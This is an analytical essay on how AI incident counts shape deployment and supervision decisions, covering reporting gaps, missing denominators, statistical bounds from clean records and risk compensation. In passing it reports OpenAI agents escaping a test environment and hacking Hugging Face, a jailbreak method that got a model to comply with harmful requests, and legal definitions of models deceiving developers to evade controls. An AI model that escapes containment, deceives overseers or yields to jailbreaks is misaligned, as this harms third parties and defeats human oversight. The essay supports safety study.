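# How measured incident rates feed back into AI deployment decisions and risk tolerance

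## The loop from incident counts to deployment decisions

Organizations that build or use AI systems keep some record of what goes wrong and use it to decide how widely to deploy a system, what to let it do, and how closely to supervise it. When the record has few entries, wider use and lighter supervision look safe. But these changes also alter the chance of the next failure, so the record soon describes conditions that no longer hold. Safety researchers studied this feedback loop in spaceflight and chemical plants long before anyone applied it to language models. Economists call a similar pattern in finance procyclical, because risk-taking rises in good times and falls in bad ones.

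The circle has five steps:

1. An AI system in use produces incidents, meaning events in which it causes harm or breaches a stated limit.
2. Somebody notices some of these incidents and writes them down.
3. The developer (the organization that builds the system) or the deployer (the one that puts it to use) turns the record into an estimate of risk.
4. The estimate changes a decision about access, supervision or the number of users.
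5. The decision changes how much the system runs and how much room for error it has, and with them the incidents of the next period.

Suppose a software company gives its programmers a coding agent, a language-model program that edits files and runs commands by itself. In the first quarter, a programmer must approve each command before the agent runs it. The programmers run 10,000 sessions and log 10 incidents, most of them minor, such as a deleted file restored from a backup. The managers consider this rate low and stop requiring approval.

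The 10,000 sessions are the exposure, the amount of use over which the company counts incidents (for a car, it would be miles driven). Ten incidents in 10,000 sessions is a measured incident rate of 1 per thousand. The true rate may be higher, since programmers can miss incidents. The approval step is part of the safety margin, the gap between normal operation and the point where harm becomes likely. Limits, supervision and restricted access maintain that gap. Risk tolerance is how much expected harm the managers accept in return for the agent's work. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's voluntary AI risk guidance, leaves each organization to set its own tolerance and describes tolerances as likely to change as systems, policies and norms evolve.

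Margin and tolerance are easy to confuse because either can lead managers to drop the approvals. After a quiet quarter, the managers may believe the agent is safer than they had thought, while accepting the same expected harm as before. Or their view of its safety may not have changed, and they have become willing to accept more harm.

### From incident to estimate

Incident counts depend first on how "incident" is defined. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls events that are only potentially harmful "AI hazards". If an AI agent tries to wipe a database and a programmer stops it in time, the event is a hazard under these definitions. A company that logs only actual harm will have no record of near misses like this, which could have caused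 harm but did not, either by luck or because a safeguard caught them.

The incident count also depends on who does the counting. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site suffered several outages. According to Financial Times reporting relayed by Fortune (2026), an internal document for a meeting about them listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the phrase was removed before the meeting. Amazon disputes the coverage. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and it blames even that incident on systems that let a user error spread too far. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor with a machine-written summary, attributes multiple severe outages to AI-assisted code. Depending on the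 account used, the number of AI incidents in those few weeks is several, one, or arguably zero.

Incentives can change the number of reported incidents without any change in the underlying danger. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, gives an example from American aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots who reported near-collisions immunity from prosecution, reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell six-fold. Anyone using those reports to measure safety would have wrongly concluded that flying had become more dangerous and then safer.

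*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) formalizes the third and fourth steps in a mathematical model. It distinguishes "state incidents", in which an AI forms or passes on a false picture of the project, from "action incidents", in which it attempts or reports something that it cannot do or is not permitted to do. Each type *i* has an intensity λᵢ, the current event rate, so the expected number of incidents over a short interval *dt* is about λᵢ·*dt*. The intensity depends on past incidents, and the supervisor takes that history into account when deciding how much to delegate. The model assumes that the supervisor observes the time and type of every relevant incident. This deliberate simplification isolates the role of history, but it removes the second step of the loop, which the Amazon dispute was almost entirely about.

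The older safety literature covers the fifth step in more detail. Marais and Leveson described the whole loop for organizations in general, in work that Marais, Saleh and Leveson (2006) later published in a journal under nearly the same title. In their account, a high accident rate leads to close oversight. As accidents become rare, people stop believing they can happen, and oversight begins to look expensive. Under budget pressure, the organization cuts training, certification and inspection, which raises risk. The accident rate does not rise at once, so in the meantime the reduced oversight appears to be just right. By the time accidents return, few people connect them with cuts made long before.

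Marais and Leveson classify this as a balancing loop, one that counteracts change, because accidents eventually bring oversight back. Learning from accidents may be tolerable when the harm is deleted files, but it is not tolerable at a chemical plant.

### A falling rate and a rising total

Suppose that in the second quarter, with approvals off, the company's programmers run 100,000 sessions and log 50 incidents. The measured rate has halved to 0.5 per thousand, but the number of incidents is five times as high. A manager who relies on the rate will conclude that dropping the approvals went well and may look for another check to drop.

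Total expected harm is the incident rate multiplied by the exposure and the average harm per incident. If the average harm stays the same, the total rises whenever exposure grows by a larger factor than the rate shrinks. Here exposure grew tenfold, so the rate would have had to fall from 1 to 0.1 per thousand to keep the company at 10 incidents a quarter.

The average can also hide an increase in risk. Suppose 10,000 of the second-quarter sessions are the same difficult work as before, and without approvals they now produce 20 incidents instead of 10. The other 90,000 are easy jobs that people didn't previously give the agent, and they produce 30. The total is still 50 incidents in 100,000 sessions, so the company's overall rate has halved even though the rate in its original work has doubled.

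US commercial aviation averaged 6 fatal accidents a year in 1994–96. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the number could reach 9 by 2007 if flight hours grew as projected and the accident rate stayed the same. The prospect of more accidents led officials to become stricter and demand a lower rate. In 1997, two commissions recommended cutting it by 80 percent in ten years. Arkansas Online (2007) reported that the rate had fallen by about 65 percent by the deadline, though the article's own figures, one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures before and one in about 4.5 million after, suggest a drop somewhat below 60 percent.

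Public statistics on AI incidents tend to give a total without the amount of use behind it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a raw count combines the frequency of harm per unit of use, the amount of use, and how readily people notice and report harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and interprets the rise as a sign that deployment is outrunning the capacity to check it. That may be true, but the counts alone are not enough to establish it. If use grew more than 2.4-fold over those two years and reporting held steady, the risk per use fell.

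A larger total is not necessarily a reason to scale back deployment, since 100,000 sessions presumably do far more work than 10,000. A programmer deciding whether to start one more session cares mostly about the rate, while a customer whose data the agent might leak cares about the number of leaks. The second quarter would easily meet a company's stated tolerance of one incident per thousand sessions but far exceed a tolerance of 20 incidents a quarter. It therefore matters a good deal which tolerance the managers wrote down, and whether they did so before seeing the numbers.

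### Three questions in one

Complaints about complacency usually combine three claims that need different evidence: that low incident rates cause organizations to loosen their margins, that the loosening is unjustified, and that it raises the risk. The first is about motives and causes. The second is about whether the incident record available at the time supported the decision, which is partly a statistical question when there are only a handful of incidents. The answer doesn't depend on the outcome, since a reckless decision can turn out well. The third is about what happened afterwards.

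A real counterpart of the invented company shows how far apart the answers can lie. On August 7, 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced a new default for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how, for most individual and team subscriptions, an automated classifier would now check each action and block dangerous ones, where users had previously approved actions one by one. (Human review is getting thinner elsewhere too: Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, reported that GitHub's coding assistant can now approve proposed code changes as well as comment on them.)

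Anthropic's announcement justifies the change by citing comparative tests, users' wish not to be interrupted, and a gain in output, rather than a record of few incidents.

Anthropic's own evidence makes a fairly strong case that the move from user approval to a classifier was justified. Users had been approving 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most prompts concern harmless commands, but Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The result should be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic sells the product and the testers, who were not working on their own code, had less to lose than a programmer at work. The gap remains large even after a generous discount. If the finding holds,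 the old approval step gave much less protection than it appeared to.

It is harder to tell whether the change altered the risk. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the announcement does not give the number of sessions behind each share. If the same rates held across all sessions, use would have to grow more than 2.6-fold before the total of such harm rose, and the reported gain in output is only about 25 percent more pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes). Anthropic also did not assign users to a mode, so people who chose auto mode before it was the default may have been doing different work.

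### Telling the causes of loosening apart

A laboratory may loosen its safeguards because it has recorded few incidents, because of competition, or for both reasons at once. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that each generation of AI systems that reaches users without catastrophe widens the implicit safety baseline for the next, which is the loop described here. It lists rivalry between laboratories and between the United States and China as a separate pressure. Cost is another reason. Amazon employees told the Financial Times of a target for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* sets that target beside large layoffs. Such a target increases exposure regardless of how many incidents have been recorded. The system may also have improved, in which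 case a smaller safety margin can be adequate.

Three kinds of evidence help to separate these causes, none of them decisive alone.

Evidence about timing is the easiest to obtain. Loosening should cluster around new models and safeguards if real improvement causes it, and around rivals' launches if competition does. If the incident record is the cause, margins should shrink after periods with few incidents, even when nothing else has changed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* (February 2026) found that the longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models are not the whole explanation, but it does not establish that a good record was the cause. In the text reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic's researchers suggest "a steady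 accumulation of trust" but add that some users may just be setting up the product the way they like it. A sharper test would compare users of the same version of the same agent who had recently suffered an incident with those who had not. If both groups relaxed their oversight equally, the record would be a poor explanation.

A company's stated reasons for a decision are direct evidence, but they are also the easiest evidence to alter to make the company look better. Few companies will announce that they dropped a safeguard to keep pace with a rival. Documents written before a decision therefore deserve more weight than the announcement that follows it. Drafts also deserve more weight than final versions, as the phrase that disappeared from the Amazon document suggests.

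An organization's response to a worsening incident record is the most telling evidence of why it loosened supervision. If it did so because incidents were rare, it has a reason to tighten supervision when they increase, but if it was saving wages or matching a competitor, it has no such reason unless the incidents cost it more than the supervision would. If it loosened supervision because the system had really improved, one bad quarter need not overturn good test results, though several should. After the Amazon outages, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. That would be an example of tightening after a bad record, but Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false.

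The evidence from drug companies is stronger. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, examined how firms behave after a serious error, and UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) summarizes the results. Of 146 pharmaceutical companies, 48 had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Afterwards they applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but this caution faded over time. The pattern is good evidence that a bad record makes firms more cautious. It is weaker evidence that a quiet record makes them less so, because the study attributes the loss of caution to staff turnover, reorganization, investors and new executives as well as to long periods without an error.

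A deployer can also build in a rule that automatically restores a safety margin. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, if the agent cannot make progress. This rule applies within a single session. In its announcement, Anthropic does not specify a level of harm across all sessions at which manual approval of each action would again become the default for everyone.

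## How AI incidents are counted and what a quiet record can show

A rule that restores supervision after a certain number of incidents works only if somebody counts the incidents. Inside a company, programmers or a security team usually count them. Outside companies, most counts come from two public databases that draw on news reports, and a few governments have begun to require reports of the most serious cases. Hardly any of these counts come with a measure of exposure, such as how much the AI systems were used.

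### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects alleged harms and near-harms that involve an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 1,460 incidents, based on 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles. Just 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of those submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some run keyword searches. Human editors then decide what counts as a separate incident.

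The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. At the start of December 2026, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 entries, up from about 18,935 some three weeks earlier, an increase of roughly 30 a day.

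Many of these entries involve no harm. Of the 14,530 that Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in the year, 5,312 were hazards, a label that covers much more than near misses. The OECD's hazards for December 1, 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center into orbit. Another OECD entry, *Tesla to Allow Disabling of FSD Steering Wheel Safety Feature*, concerns a plan to let experienced users of Tesla's driver-assistance software switch off the reminder to keep their hands on the wheel. The hazard in that case is the loosening of a safety margin, and nobody had yet been harmed.

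The incidents vary just as much in severity. One entry covers an AI assistant that deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. Another covers an attack on Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organizations. That attack may be counted twice, because another entry from the same day appears to describe it too, along with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. Double counting is a known weakness of the method, because the monitor gathers articles about an event for four days and may count later articles as new events.

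Gaps in collection can also look like a drop in incidents. RockCyber, a security firm, cites an analysis of the AIID that attributes a dip in 2022 to limited collection rather than a real decline. TIME's Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the database rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. If the analysis is right, part of that rise came from collection returning to normal.

### The missing denominator

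The OECD divides its incident count by the volume of AI news rather than by how much AI is used. According to its monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference presentation, found the share stable. Either result could occur while AI systems became more dangerous per use, because more news about product launches lowers the share even if the number of accidents stays the same.

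*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) treats driverless cars as the one field that has largely escaped this difficulty, because companies and regulators can count miles. In medicine, people would first have to agree on what to count. A hospital could divide injuries by the number of outputs its software produces, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or the number of patient encounters in which the software is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries can look hundreds of times rarer per output than per patient.

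Coding agents raise a similar problem. If programmers let the agent work for 40 minutes at a time instead of 20, the incident rate per session may double even though each command is as risky as before. To compare two quarters, a company needs a unit that stays the same size when the company changes how it uses the agent.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to build a denominator for cases in which chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support. They started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and extended it to other chatbots in proportion to web traffic. They estimated that conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose about 1.7-fold, from about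 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent.

The databases contained almost none of this. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Most of the harm they could attribute to the 2025 entries came from two broad reports, one about OpenAI's user figures and one about harmful chatbot personas. Their own estimate is also uncertain, since it assumes that every company's chatbot behaves like OpenAI's. When they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, they found only a 58.6 percent probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 31.6 percent probability that the data supported no classification.

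### What developers must report by law

Legal duties to report could in principle fill the gap, but so far they cover only a few kinds of event. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It concerns developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models pass. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

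- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

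Developers have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event arose from the developer's internal use, but it need not include how many people were using the model or for how long.

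Members of the public can also file reports through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are confidential. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the state will publish anonymized, aggregated information once a year from 2027.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California held that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to amend the law to require developers to monitor models for such break-ins during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, also concludes that California still has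 to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first yearly summary could list few or no incidents, and readers would be wrong to take that as a sign of a safe year.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses nearly the same definitions but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The first report to the governor and legislature is due from January 2028. The new state office may also write more reporting rules, so it could ask for exposure figures.

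The EU's AI Act covers more companies. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while incidents with "high-risk" systems go to national authorities. Santoro expected the reporting rules to take effect in August 2026. An amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the EU reports.

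Other industries also collect reports of milder events, including near misses, which are often the only information available about harms too rare to have happened yet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and treats near-miss reports and voluntary channels as design choices alongside mandatory thresholds.

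### How missed incidents lower the rate

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters an event must pass to reach a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, and record it; the record must reach someone willing to report it; the database must pick up the report; and the event must fit the database's definition. If each filter lets through 70 percent of events, about 12 percent pass all six. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer has a good chance of getting through, but harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes certain postcodes has almost none.

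A company's own log has the same problem on a smaller scale. The measured incident rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of incidents that people notice and write down. If that share halves, the measured rate halves too, even though the danger to users hasn't changed.

The software company logged 10 incidents in 10,000 sessions with approvals on, and 50 in 100,000 with approvals off. If programmers who approve every command notice half of all incidents, and those who look only at the finished work notice a quarter, then there were really 20 incidents with approvals on and 200 with approvals off, or 2 per thousand sessions in both cases. In that case, the recorded rate fell only because programmers noticed a smaller share of incidents. This is a particular danger when a company loosens supervision, because supervisors detect incidents as well as prevent them.

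Two reviewers can estimate how many incidents are missing from a log by searching the same sessions independently. Suppose one finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found a quarter of the first one's incidents. If the second reviewer also found about a quarter of all incidents, the total is about 60, although the two found only 30 between them. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to catch the same obvious cases, which they probably do.

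### What zero incidents can prove

Even a perfect log leaves a statistical problem. Suppose each session has the same unknown probability *p* of an incident, and no session affects another. The chance that *n* sessions all pass without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

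For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) recommended it to doctors in an article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

After 10,000 clean sessions, the 95 percent upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in 10,000. If the company then expands to 10 million sessions, its clean record is compatible with up to 3,000 incidents, though the true number may be zero. A manager who wants to promise fewer than 100 incidents in those 10 million sessions would need a record of about 300,000 clean sessions to support the promise. If programmers notice only a quarter of incidents, the bound from the original 10,000 sessions rises to 12 in 10,000.

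After 10,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3 in 10,000 if there were no incidents and 4.7 in 10,000 if there was one. A clean quarter and a quarter with one incident are therefore weak grounds for opposite decisions, though they can feel very different to the people deciding. If twenty companies each run an agent that causes an average of one incident a quarter, about seven of them will have a clean quarter by chance, and those seven will appear to have the best case for dropping a safeguard.

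Rare harms require an enormous amount of evidence. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record could show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Companies have since driven far more than that hypothetical fleet could, but the same arithmetic applies to a coding agent that might destroy a hospital's records once in 100 million sessions.

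### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Engineers usually know more than that about a system, from its design, its tests and the strength of its safeguards, and Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with a record. But it requires a starting belief about how likely each possible incident rate is, and few people have one they could defend. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that someone who starts with no particular opinion should, after 1,000 hours without a failure, give only even odds on another 1,000 without one.

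Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed conservative Bayesian inference in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor makes only one limited statement, such as "I am 50 percent sure that the incident rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000." The calculation then uses whichever complete set of beliefs fits that statement and supports the system least.

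Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than some very good value ε, and let *p* be the rate the company is willing to accept. In the worst case, a good system is only just good, with a rate of exactly ε. A bad one is only just bad, with a rate barely above *p*, because that makes a lucky clean record most likely. After *n* clean sessions, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is at least

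θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000, the company will accept 1 in 10,000, and it has seen 10,000 clean sessions. An assessor who was 50 percent confident beforehand may now be 71 percent confident. One who started at 90 percent reaches 96 percent, and one who started at 10 percent reaches only 21 percent. The same clean record can support very different decisions, depending on evidence from outside it. An assessor who starts at 90 percent because the agent has caused no trouble so far is counting the same record twice.

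Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. They found that strong evidence gathered before road tests greatly reduced the amount of driving needed, but that some seemingly cautious assumptions lead to overconfidence.

### When past sessions are a poor guide

All these calculations assume that the next session resembles the earlier ones. With language models, this assumption fails most obviously when the developer releases a new version. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* that using the old version's record as a cautious starting point can be too optimistic, even if the new version really is better.

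An invented example helps explain this result. Suppose the old software was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 10 uses. After 1,000 clean uses, an assessor can be practically certain that it is perfect. Now suppose the new software is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 10,000 uses. This is an improvement, since a flawed version would fail far less often than before. But 1,000 clean uses are weak evidence against such a rare flaw, and the chance that the new software has it is still about 47 percent. An assessor who started with the same belief as for the old software would have declared the new software perfect.

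A clean overall record is weaker evidence about new uses. If only 500 of the company's 10,000 clean sessions gave the agent access to a live customer database, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 incidents per thousand for those sessions, twenty times the bound for the record as a whole. Yet a good overall record might persuade managers to grant such access more often.

Sessions may also fail together. Suppose the 10,000 sessions came from 100 teams, each of which used the agent 100 times on the same project. Sessions within a team share code, instructions and habits, so they provide less information than 10,000 unrelated sessions would. If the correlation within teams is only 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics makes the sample equivalent to about 900 independent sessions and raises the upper bound to more than 3 per thousand. When every customer runs the same model,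 one flaw can affect them all in the same week, so the harm may come as one large loss instead of many small ones.

Attackers break the assumption most thoroughly, because they look for the input that fails. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took harmful requests that models normally refuse and varied them at random, for instance by shuffling letters and changing capitals. With up to 10,000 variations per request, they got GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that time, to comply with 89 percent of the requests. Thousands of refusals in a row had shown little about whether the next attempt would fail. Public data on attacks are also thin. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not announce themselves and nobody reports failed attacks.

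How much reassurance a clean record offers also depends on the severity of the feared event. After 10,000 clean sessions, the rule of three still allows for a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If the event would cost $5,000, the expected loss is at most $1.50 per session, which may be acceptable. If it would cost $1 billion, the limit is $300,000 per session, and the record offers no useful reassurance. SB 53 counts mainly events of that size, so an absence of reports under the law is very weak evidence about the dangers it is meant to address.

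### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Researchers can learn more than failure counts tell them if they can measure how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating a query's elicitation probability, the chance that submitting the query produces a particular unwanted behavior. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, a tester who submits the query once will almost certainly see a harmless reply. A tester who estimates the probability directly can see that the query is much more dangerous than one with a chance of 1 in a billion.

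Their method then concentrates on the worst queries in the sample. The highest failure probability among 1,000 queries tends to exceed the highest among 100, and extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, describes how this maximum grows with sample size. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the upper tail of a transformed probability and extend it to the number of queries expected after release. For behaviors such as help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, their forecasts held for up to a thousandfold increase in queries. A developer could learn from a small test that wide release will probably produce a failure, even if every reply in the test was harmless.

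This forecast improves on the rule of three, which uses only whether an incident happened. But it still requires test queries that resemble those of real users, and the developer must name the unwanted behavior in advance. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) addresses the first requirement by having a new model answer old user conversations before its release. This covers past use well, but long agent sessions are harder to replay because the agent's actions change what it encounters next.

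### The case for expanding on a good record

A company doesn't necessarily have to wait for proof of safety before it deploys an AI system. A rule that required hundreds of millions of safe miles before the first passenger ride would have kept driverless cars in testing for decades, and the delay would have done harm if the cars turned out to be safer than human drivers. Some harms also appear only in real use. The strongest argument for loosening restrictions after a good record is that society learns whether a system is safe by deploying it on a limited scale and expanding its use if nothing goes wrong.

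Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause great damage. Society learns about the danger over time, and as long as no bad news arrives, it becomes less convinced that the technology is dangerous. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. This is very like the loop that safety researchers fear, in which a quiet period justifies wider use. The model favors a slow start because some sectors may be unable to go back to the older technology after damage appears.

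In their main model, information arrives with time, however much people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. If society learns about harm only by using AI, it learns nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The argument for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse it. The two models lead to different conclusions about speed mostly because they rest on different assumptions about where the information comes from.

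In safety engineering, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) showed mathematically in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* that cautious expansion can be sound under the right conditions. Suppose an assessor has good grounds to be 90 percent sure that an agent will never cause a certain kind of accident, and the agent has completed 10,000 sessions without one. Under the same worst-case reasoning as before, the chance of an accident is at most about 2.6 percent over the next 10,000 sessions, about 7 percent over the next 100,000, and just under 10 percent over the next 10 million. Small steps keep the near-term risk low, and each step completed without an accident helps justify the next. However, 90 percent confidence that an accident will *never* happen is hard to justify for a language model that can misread any instruction.

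How much gradual expansion helps depends on whether the danger can be detected in time. Suppose a company plans 10 million sessions worth $1 each, and there is a 10 percent chance that its agent is bad and does an average of $5 of harm per session. Deploying at once has an expected value of $5 million. The company could instead run 10,000 trial sessions and stop if it sees an incident.

If a bad agent causes a $5,000 incident once in 1,000 sessions, the trial will almost certainly expose it, which raises the expected value by about $4 million, to about $9 million. If the agent instead causes a $5 million incident once in a million sessions, the average harm is the same, but the trial will show no incidents 99 times out of 100. The trial then raises the expected value by only about $40,000, to $5.04 million.

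The trial also fails if the company expands before harm has had time to appear. For example, an agent might introduce a security flaw that attackers find a year later. The trial also fails if the company cannot reverse the deployment, perhaps because it has dismissed the people who used to do the work, or because a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to copy.

Companies also need a reason to stop expanding. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt new technology too fast when others bear part of the damage, so even a company that interprets its record correctly may expand further than society would want. What one company learns from an accident also helps its competitors only if they hear of it. Under SB 53, the report goes confidentially to the state, and a rival about to release a similar model may see only a number in a yearly summary.

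## Why safer systems may be used more dangerously

A company can interpret its incident record correctly and still have as many incidents as before, because it may respond to a safety improvement by taking on riskier work. Suppose the software company installs a filter that blocks half of its agent's harmful commands. If nothing else changed, 10 incidents a quarter would become 5. But the managers now consider the agent safe enough to give it access to the live customer database, which they had kept off limits. If incidents settle at 8 a quarter, the wider access has offset part of the improvement. At 10 it has offset all of it, and at 12 the company has more incidents than before the filter.

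In what economists call risk compensation, people use a system more dangerously because it has become safer or seems to have. This trade is deliberate, unlike the gradual drift that occurs when an organization gets used to its own warnings, and it may be a good one. If the work on the database is valuable enough, the managers could reasonably accept 12 incidents.

### A laboratory's choice

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell described the trade with a model of a single AI laboratory. People outside the laboratory first do some amount of safety work, *S*. The laboratory then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its system is or how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe, which the laboratory values at zero, or proves safe. The chance that it proves safe, which Trammell calls survival, is e^(−*C*/*S*). If it does, the laboratory gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is the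 value of life without the system. The laboratory therefore maximizes

e^(−*C*/*S*) · (*C* + *k*)

A little more capability raises the second factor and lowers the first. At the best choice the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to *C* is zero:

e^(−*C*/*S*) · [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*] = 0

*C* = *S* − *k*

With that choice, the chance of survival is e^(−(*S* − *k*)/*S*), or e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)). (If *S* is smaller than *k*, the laboratory does best to choose *C* = 0 and take no risk at all.)

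| Value of life without the system (*k*) | Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.37 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 0.22 |
| −1 | 4 | 5 | 0.29 |

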